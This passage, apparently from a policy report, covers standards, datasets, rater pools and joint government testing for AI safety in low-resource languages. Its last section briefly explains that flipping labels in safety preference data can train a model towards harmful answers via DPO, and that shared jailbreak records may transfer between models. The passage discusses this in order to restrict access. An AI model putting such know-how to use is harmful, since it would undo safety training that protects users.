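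These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. JTC 21, a committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing them, including one on the quality and governance of datasets. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, regulators will presume that a developer who follows it has met the part of the law it covers.

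The existing ISO/IEC standard can't fill this gap. Europe has adopted Part 4 of the data quality series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), but its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no linked EU directive or regulation. A lab can follow the standard voluntarily and still have to prove separately that it complies with the Act.

Different rules have applied to general-purpose models, which include most chatbots, since August 2025. Developers must give the AI Office information about their training data on request and publish a summary that describes the data's linguistic characteristics. Outsiders may therefore learn which languages a model was trained on, but not who rated its answers in those languages.

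The code of practice, which independent experts published in July 2025, goes further for the most capable models. Their developers must have qualified teams test for severe risks and normally bring in outside evaluators too. The code focuses mainly on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation, so bad advice about a local pesticide is outside its main focus. Testers might well try attacks in other languages, but the code sets no minimum number of languages.

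### American frameworks and the White House accord

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The supplement lists differences in performance between languages as a risk and recommends diverse red teams. It is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable.

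Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made more specific promises on 29 September 2026, in a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December they met the government's AI task force and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

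The accord's announced goals concern how companies supervise themselves, not raters or languages. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That may be too dismissive, because an auditor with access to a company's records could learn things that outsiders currently can't. But auditors need something to measure against, and the January standards could require companies to record how many native speakers checked each language, at almost no cost to companies of this size. Without a requirement of this kind, auditors will have little reason to examine how each language was checked.

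### Guidelines for hiring raters

Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016, has published guidelines for companies that buy data work. Under these guidelines, a company should pay every worker above the local living wage, run a pilot before the main project, choose workers suited to the task, and give them tested instructions and a regular channel for questions. Google DeepMind helped test the guidelines and adopted them in 2022.

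The advice fits the evidence on quality. A pilot would show whether raters understand the instructions before they label 10,000 answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT team relied on a shared chat room for hard cases. Choosing suitable workers could also mean hiring people who know the country as well as the language, though the guidelines leave this to the buyer. The guidelines deal directly with pay, unlike most of the technical standards, but a lab can endorse them, hire through a data vendor and never find out what the vendor pays. Labour law covers some of these pay issues, though usually not for freelancers abroad.

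### What none of these documents requires

No document here requires a minimum level of rater agreement in each language. ISO's standard on annotation projects covers consistency between raters but sets no figure, and the Chinese labelling standard limits failures at review but doesn't separate them by language. A fixed minimum would be a bad idea because a lab could meet it by recruiting people who think alike. Requiring labs to publish the number of raters, their raw agreement and their kappa for each language would be better, so that readers can judge for themselves.

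The standards set no firm minimum for language coverage either. China's appendix comes closest because it calls for tests in every language that a service supports. But "supports" is vague. Models can answer in many languages that their developers never advertise, and a lab could avoid testing in Igbo by leaving it off the official list. A rule based on actual use would be harder to evade. For example, it could require labs to test every language in which they have more than 100,000 monthly users.

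The third gap is that countries don't recognise each other's tests. China's registration process doesn't exempt services that have passed a safety evaluation elsewhere. The AI Act allows the EU to authorise assessors from countries with which it has an agreement, but they would assess systems against EU rules. This leaves AI roughly where medicines were before ICH, when companies repeated tests for each market. Repeating tests is much easier for AI, since a lab can rerun a set of questions in hours, but the work of the native speakers who write the questions and judge the answers is harder to repeat. Governments have run some joint tests, but a good result in one doesn't count as approval in any country.

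### Who sits on the committees

Each member country has one vote at ISO. The AI subcommittee that prepared the data quality series, SC 42, has participating members from a few dozen countries, including Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, and the American standards institute runs its secretariat. Drafting takes years of meetings, and experts generally need an employer to pay for their time, which favours large companies and rich countries. Even if every country took part, not every language would be represented, because a country such as Nigeria has over 500 languages and only one vote.

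Europe's committee, JTC 21, has a similar imbalance. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of its members came from companies or consultancies. A wider group of nearly 1,000 participants commented on the code of practice, but the independent experts decided what went into it.

The 41 organisations behind China's labelling standard are all Chinese. They include Baidu, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, Tsinghua University, a research centre of the Beijing police and at least one data vendor, Magic Data. DeepSeek and MiniMax helped write the companion standard. Neither standard lists a contributor that represents raters or is devoted to Uyghur or Tibetan. The White House accord is narrower still, as its only private signatories are six large American companies.

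Raters would have noticed practical problems that the drafters missed. For example, none of these documents limits how many violent threats a rater can be given to label per hour, and someone who has labelled them for eight hours knows how many a person can read carefully in an hour.

### Would common standards help small labs?

A small lab that orders 5,000 comparisons in Yoruba may not know what checks to ask the data vendor for, and it brings too little business to have much leverage. A common standard would let it add one line to the contract requiring separate reviewers, exams for raters and a record of every correction. Vendors that already run these checks for a large customer could offer them to a small one at little extra cost. Labs could also use one another's data more easily if every dataset came with the same kinds of information about its raters.

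The main argument against common standards is that small labs have to do about as much work to comply as large ones. A 100-page self-assessment takes about as much work for a start-up with ten employees as for Alibaba. Access to the rules can also be a problem. A seller's page for SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) offers an English translation of the labelling standard for $459, and ISO also charges for most of its standards. That is a small sum for a company but a nuisance for a volunteer project. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs in the United States objected in August when the government kept its new rules for frontier models private. Smaller labs can't prepare for those rules if only their larger competitors have seen them.

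Staffing rules could be worse for small languages. Read strictly, China's labelling standard requires at least three people for each batch of safety items: one to label, another to review, and a third who did neither to check a sample. That is easy in Mandarin, but a lab with only three Igala raters would need all of them for every batch and would have nobody left to arbitrate a dispute. If the lab couldn't meet the rule, it might drop Igala from its official languages, which would leave Igala speakers with an untested model. A sensible standard would allow smaller teams in such languages as long as the lab disclosed it.

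Standards also risk spreading one country's values. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an earlier version of the Chinese safety standard focused mainly on content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. If a vendor in Central Asia trained its raters on the 31 risks to win Chinese customers, it might apply the same labels to other customers' data. American and European lists also reflect choices about what matters, such as the AI Act's focus on fundamental rights, though they restrict political speech much less.

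This is a good reason to reject another country's list of harms, but not its rules on process. Separate reviewers, exams and correction records work equally well whether or not a lab wants its model to discuss Tiananmen Square freely. ICH similarly harmonised how companies run and record drug trials, while each regulator still decides which drugs to approve.

Local lists of harms can also be fairly systematic. Lemofouet and colleagues describe ML-Bench, a safety test in 14 languages whose developers based it on regional regulations instead of translating one set of English rules. Written law is a convenient starting point, but native speakers would still have to add dangers that the law omits and leave out laws that exist to protect the government from criticism.

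## What can labs share so that each need not build its own rater pool?

A lab that knows only three people who read Igala well can't give them enough work for the whole year, but several labs could share them. Labs already share human preference data, training recipes and datasets built by native speakers, and governments have begun to test models together. These resources save work, though few cover safety in low-resource languages.

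### Open human preference data

Anthropic's comparisons from 2022 are all in English and came from 115 people. Three newer datasets draw on many more people: PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024); NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025); and Meta's Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

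| | PRISM | HelpSteer3 | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 27,172 sets of rated answers | 40,476 comparisons | 233,319 comparisons |
| Raters | 1,500, born in 75 countries | over 6,400, from 77 countries and regions | 3,603, in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Languages | 99% English | 80% English and code, 20% in 13 other languages | 34% English; the rest French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi |
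| Recruited through | Prolific | Scale AI and Translated, a language company | a data-labelling platform |
| Licence | ratings free to reuse; model answers for non-commercial use | free to reuse, even commercially | free to reuse, even commercially |
| Main funders | Meta, Microsoft, Open Philanthropy, US National Science Foundation | NVIDIA | Meta |

Kirk and colleagues recruited samples that roughly matched the British and American populations, then ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate the sample. They paid participants £9 an hour. Because everyone had to speak English, the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, but their opinions differed widely. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Americans preferred their top-ranked model only 45% of the time when comparing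 it with up to three others.

For HelpSteer3, three to five people judged each pair of answers. Wang and colleagues report weighted kappas above 0.85, but they calculated these after discarding outlying ratings and any pair on which the raters still strongly disagreed. The figures therefore can't be compared with kappas other teams report for unfiltered labels. Raters also had to explain their choices in English, which excludes people who speak only Korean or Indonesian. The dataset has only about 170 Indonesian comparisons.

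One result suggests that ratings in other languages can improve a reward model even in English. A reward model trained on the English data chose the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. With a model trained only on the 8,063 comparisons in other languages, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two groups of raters came from different vendors, so language may not explain the difference.

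Hiring more raters doesn't fix a lack of variety in the answers they choose between. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. The models' English answers almost always favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. For example, some users who write that they are struggling with a loss would like an answer that draws on their faith. If all four answers on offer are secular, a religious rater has to pick one of them, and the dataset doesn't record what that rater wanted.

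When models generated four answers independently, the set included one with traditional values 15% of the time, on average. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Meta used this technique for its Community Alignment dataset. It paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a lab can see where raters disagree.

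Evidence that labs use these datasets is uneven. NVIDIA has trained its own models on HelpSteer3, and Banerjee's team used it to compare human and synthetic data. Researchers have used the other two mainly in experiments. None of the three is a safety dataset, and Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts from theirs. A lab that wants native speakers' ideas of harm would do better to start with the much smaller Aya red-teaming set.

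### Open recipes and code

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes nearly everything needed to repeat its training. *Tülu 3* (2024) covers the stages after pre-training: training on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model Ai2 built from scratch. In announcing it, Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data". The code and model weights are free for commercial use. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million to this work, about half of it public money.

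A lab that follows this recipe doesn't need raters to compare answers. For the Think version of Olmo 3, which reasons at length before answering, Ai2 paired answers from a large and a tiny Qwen model to 200,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers also ranked answers, but Ai2 used only the prompts. Ai2 used AI judges for other data. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), GPT-4o rated answers from 22 models for Tülu 3, and a language model judged half the pairs in another Olmo 3 dataset.

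Only 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts (about 6%) are in the safety category, and 4,078 (about 2%) are in the multilingual category. The larger Think model's safety score rose only from 64.8 to 65.3 with preference training, then reached 68.8 after reinforcement learning and 83.6 after a longer run. The recipe is a good starting point for a lab that wants a capable model, but the lab would still have to add most of the safety data for Hausa or Telugu.

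There is good evidence that others reuse the recipe's parts. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used Tülu 3's preference data to train SmolLM3. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used the same data as its baseline and got better results on standard tests by training models on its own selection from open datasets. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* reports that Nextcloud, a collaboration platform whose users include Germany's federal government, chose Olmo 3. This shows demand for the finished model, but it doesn't show that another lab has retrained it.

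Open data also lets outsiders look for the causes of a model's behaviour, though they don't always find them. *How Language Models Learn Taste* reports that Olmo 3 7B, when asked to choose a sauce, picked pesto 5% of the time before post-training and 67% after preference training. The paper also studied the brands that models favour. A search of 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice on 26 kinds of product found the favoured brand in three preferred answers and one rejected answer. If models can acquire a taste with almost no explicit examples, a lab that checks shared data for unwanted political opinions may miss some.

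Ai2 is still adding to these resources. On 30 November 2026, it released Olmicro, five small models with copies saved throughout training so that researchers can study when an ability appears. The next day, it published *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, which describes an open research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments.

### Communities of native speakers

Masakhane, a network of African researchers founded in 2019, involves native speakers at every stage of its work, from choosing texts to checking results. Its members have built datasets for translation and for recognising names. Many of the same people produced AfriHate, in which native speakers labelled hateful and abusive tweets in 15 African languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Twi. These teams have already written guidelines, trained annotators and settled disputes in languages where most labs would start from nothing,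 although labelling tweets is a different task from comparing a chatbot's answers. Google's charitable arm gave Masakhane's African languages hub $3 million in 2025.

SEACrowd, which grew out of the Indonesian project NusaCrowd, gathers existing Southeast Asian datasets into one catalogue with a common format. The catalogue includes data in nearly 1,000 languages, but SEACrowd's benchmark tests models in only 36. Contributors were not paid wages but could earn co-authorship of the resulting paper. Licences vary by dataset, so a company has to check each one.

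The largest effort of this kind is Cohere's Aya project. According to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), 3,000 people in 119 countries took part, and the dataset includes more than 200,000 human-curated examples in 65 languages. Other labs use the dataset. For example, nearly all the multilingual prompts in Olmo 3's later training come from Aya.

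Aya also shows how fragile a volunteer team can be. The Burmese team started with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew when the civil war in Myanmar intensified. The coordinator for Armenian left because of another conflict. Power cuts ended some meetings early, and 46% of users reached the data collection site through a mobile browser. In many languages a few people wrote most of the examples, so the French data might reflect France but little of Senegal. A lab that relies on such a group needs more than one contact and a tool that works on a cheap phone.

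### Joint testing by governments

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and in November 2024 these institutes formed an international network. Institutes can share testing without pooling all their raters, because each can provide speakers of the languages it covers.

Singapore's institute led the main multilingual exercise in 2025. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models in ten languages: English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An AI judge assessed the answers, and people also reviewed them.

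Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability varied in the same way, so people still had to check its verdicts. The participants also found that translations needed to fit the local culture and that human annotators needed clearer guidelines. Academic teams had met the same problems, but finding them together gave the institutes a common method. A later exercise on AI agents also used several languages.

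Peppin and colleagues had criticised international safety efforts, including the network's launch, for not giving languages a prominent place. The ten-language exercise partly answers that criticism, but only a few of the ten languages have little digital text, and labs are not obliged to act on the results. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name drops "safety" and fits a narrower role, in which members develop ways of measuring AI and each government decides what to do about the results.

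### Recommendations and public money

Peppin and colleagues make three main recommendations to governments and funders:

- Support open test sets, both translated and locally written, and pay for long-term annotation in endangered languages.
- Encourage developers to report which languages each model supports and how well it performs in each, and study which languages safety research leaves out.
- Fund research on languages other than English, including computing power for safety work in regions that have little.

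The advice comes from employees of Cohere, which sells multilingual models and would benefit from the spending they recommend, but it fits the evidence. Most of it would also be cheap to follow. For example, publishing results by language costs a developer almost nothing once it has run the tests.

In *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and South Korea's AI safety institute propose building safety in phases. They start with whether a model can recognise a language's script and understand the text, then move to following instructions, reasoning in context and recognising uncertainty, and finally to full alignment and monitoring. They argue that most low-resource languages can't yet be tested systematically for safety, because models don't understand them well enough for the tests to mean much.

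That order makes sense for training, as Qwen's incoherent Swahili answers showed. But a lab should test for harm as soon as people can use a model in their language, even if the results are rough, because a model such as Mistral can already give harmful help in fluent Swahili.

Public bodies announced more goals than money in 2026. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, several leading American and Indian labs voluntarily promised to improve their evaluations across languages and cultures. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to give developing countries skills, data and computing power. UNDP supports Local Language Accelerators in countries including Mexico, Namibia and Serbia, though Song and colleagues give no budget for them.

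Rater teams would need only a tiny part of such a fund. A team of 20 part-time raters would cost $52,000 a year in wages, so one team in each of 100 languages would cost $5.2 million, or less than 0.2% of $3 billion. Managers, equipment and higher wages in some countries might double or triple the total, but it would still be small compared with the cost of computing power.

### Sharing the team as well as the data

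Shared comparisons go out of date. PRISM's participants rated models from late 2023, and the answers in HelpSteer3 come from models that were popular in August 2024. Bai's team benefited from fresh comparisons of its own newest models, which a lab can't get from a public dataset. Public tests also lose value over time because their questions end up in training data. Ai2 removes training examples that overlap heavily with its test questions, but a lab that skips this step may get an inflated score.

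Labs can reuse prompts and guidelines for longer than comparisons of model answers. A new model can answer an old question about pesticides, and a native speaker can judge the new answer. Slang and political threats change, so labs still need to add new prompts regularly.

Labs could therefore share a team of raters. Suppose a university in northern Nigeria employs 20 Hausa speakers for five hours a week, and five labs split the wages. Each lab would pay $10,400 a year and get about 10,000 comparisons of its own model's answers. The raters would have steadier work, and experienced ones could train others. Labs might worry about rivals seeing unreleased models, but the university could hide which lab's model produced each answer. It would be harder to keep the team together when one lab leaves, much as trial sites struggled to keep staff between trials.

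### Whose preferences?

Even fresh ratings from one country may work poorly for another. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the Community Alignment dataset. The model's values moved closer to those measured in India but not to those measured in Brazil, although they had more data from Brazil than from India. They couldn't test their own method in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because the recruitment platform Prolific couldn't supply enough people there.

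The method starts with the Integrated Values Survey, in which interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries, mostly face to face. Language models turned the answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs. A model trained on one country's pairs moved 16% to 28% closer to that country's measured values. Indian and Japanese evaluators chose its answers as more typical of their country over 70% of the time. The result for Brazil was 58%, which could have been chance.

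This is a cheap way to reach countries with few online raters, but it reproduces whatever people told the interviewers. If a respondent thought bribery was justifiable or men had a greater right to jobs than women, the models wrote answers defending those views. A lab that trains on such data has to decide which local values to follow. The pairs are also in English and concern general values, so they can't teach a model that a product sold in Kano is toxic.

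Training on answers from other models can also pass on those models' values. Chinese models had written much of the reasoning Ai2 collected, so its developers filtered out the parts that reflected Chinese political values. They could do this because they knew what to look for. A team in Addis Ababa might want to remove American assumptions as well, and those are harder to notice when nearly every available model has them.

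### Who owns the data?

Communities may object when volunteers build a dataset for their language and a foreign company then sells a product based on it. Marivate describes several licences meant to address this concern. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, uses the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, which lets the community refuse uses that don't benefit Māori. The Nwulite Obodo licence, developed in Africa, gives users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich ones. The Esethu framework, first used for isiXhosa speech, aims to spend income from a dataset on creating more data.

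Ai2's developers discarded examples with non-commercial or unclear licences, and other cautious labs probably do the same. A licence that protects Igala speakers from exploitation could therefore also keep Igala out of the open models they might want to use. A clear two-tier licence, free for research and local use but with a published price for large companies, would be better than a general ban on commercial use.

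Paying people directly avoids some of the conflict. Karya, an Indian non-profit, pays data workers well above the local minimum wage and gives them a share when it resells their work. Marivate also suggests endowments and money from development banks, because a dataset still needs someone to correct errors and decide who may use it after a project grant ends. UNDP lets communities and their local partners decide on ownership and revenue in its language projects. It's still unclear who can represent the speakers of a language when there are 50 million of them, but a university or broadcaster they already trust is a more plausible steward than a lab abroad.

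### Keeping safety data from misuse

Safety data can teach the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In a preference dataset, each harmful request comes with a safe answer marked as better and a harmful one marked as worse. Anyone who swaps the two labels can use DPO to train a model towards the harmful answers. Sharing records of successful attacks is riskier still, since the same attacks may work on other models.

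Labs should set access rules according to the content rather than keep everything secret. They could publish ordinary harmful prompts, along with guidelines and raters' verdicts. A question about how to forge an identity card, for example, gives a criminal very little, and language models can write thousands like it. Labs could restrict working attacks to organisations whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Ai2 asks people to accept terms before they download some of its safety data, but it grants access automatically, so the terms deter only people who would feel bound by them.

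For the most sensitive tests, the owner needn't share the data. A lab could give a safety institute or a language community access to its model, and the testers could run their private questions and return only scores and a description of the failures. This would also keep the questions out of training data, so the test would remain useful for longer. The lab would have to trust a score it couldn't fully inspect, and small labs could lose out if the testers served large ones first. Public funders could require testers to reserve time for small labs and publish their methods.
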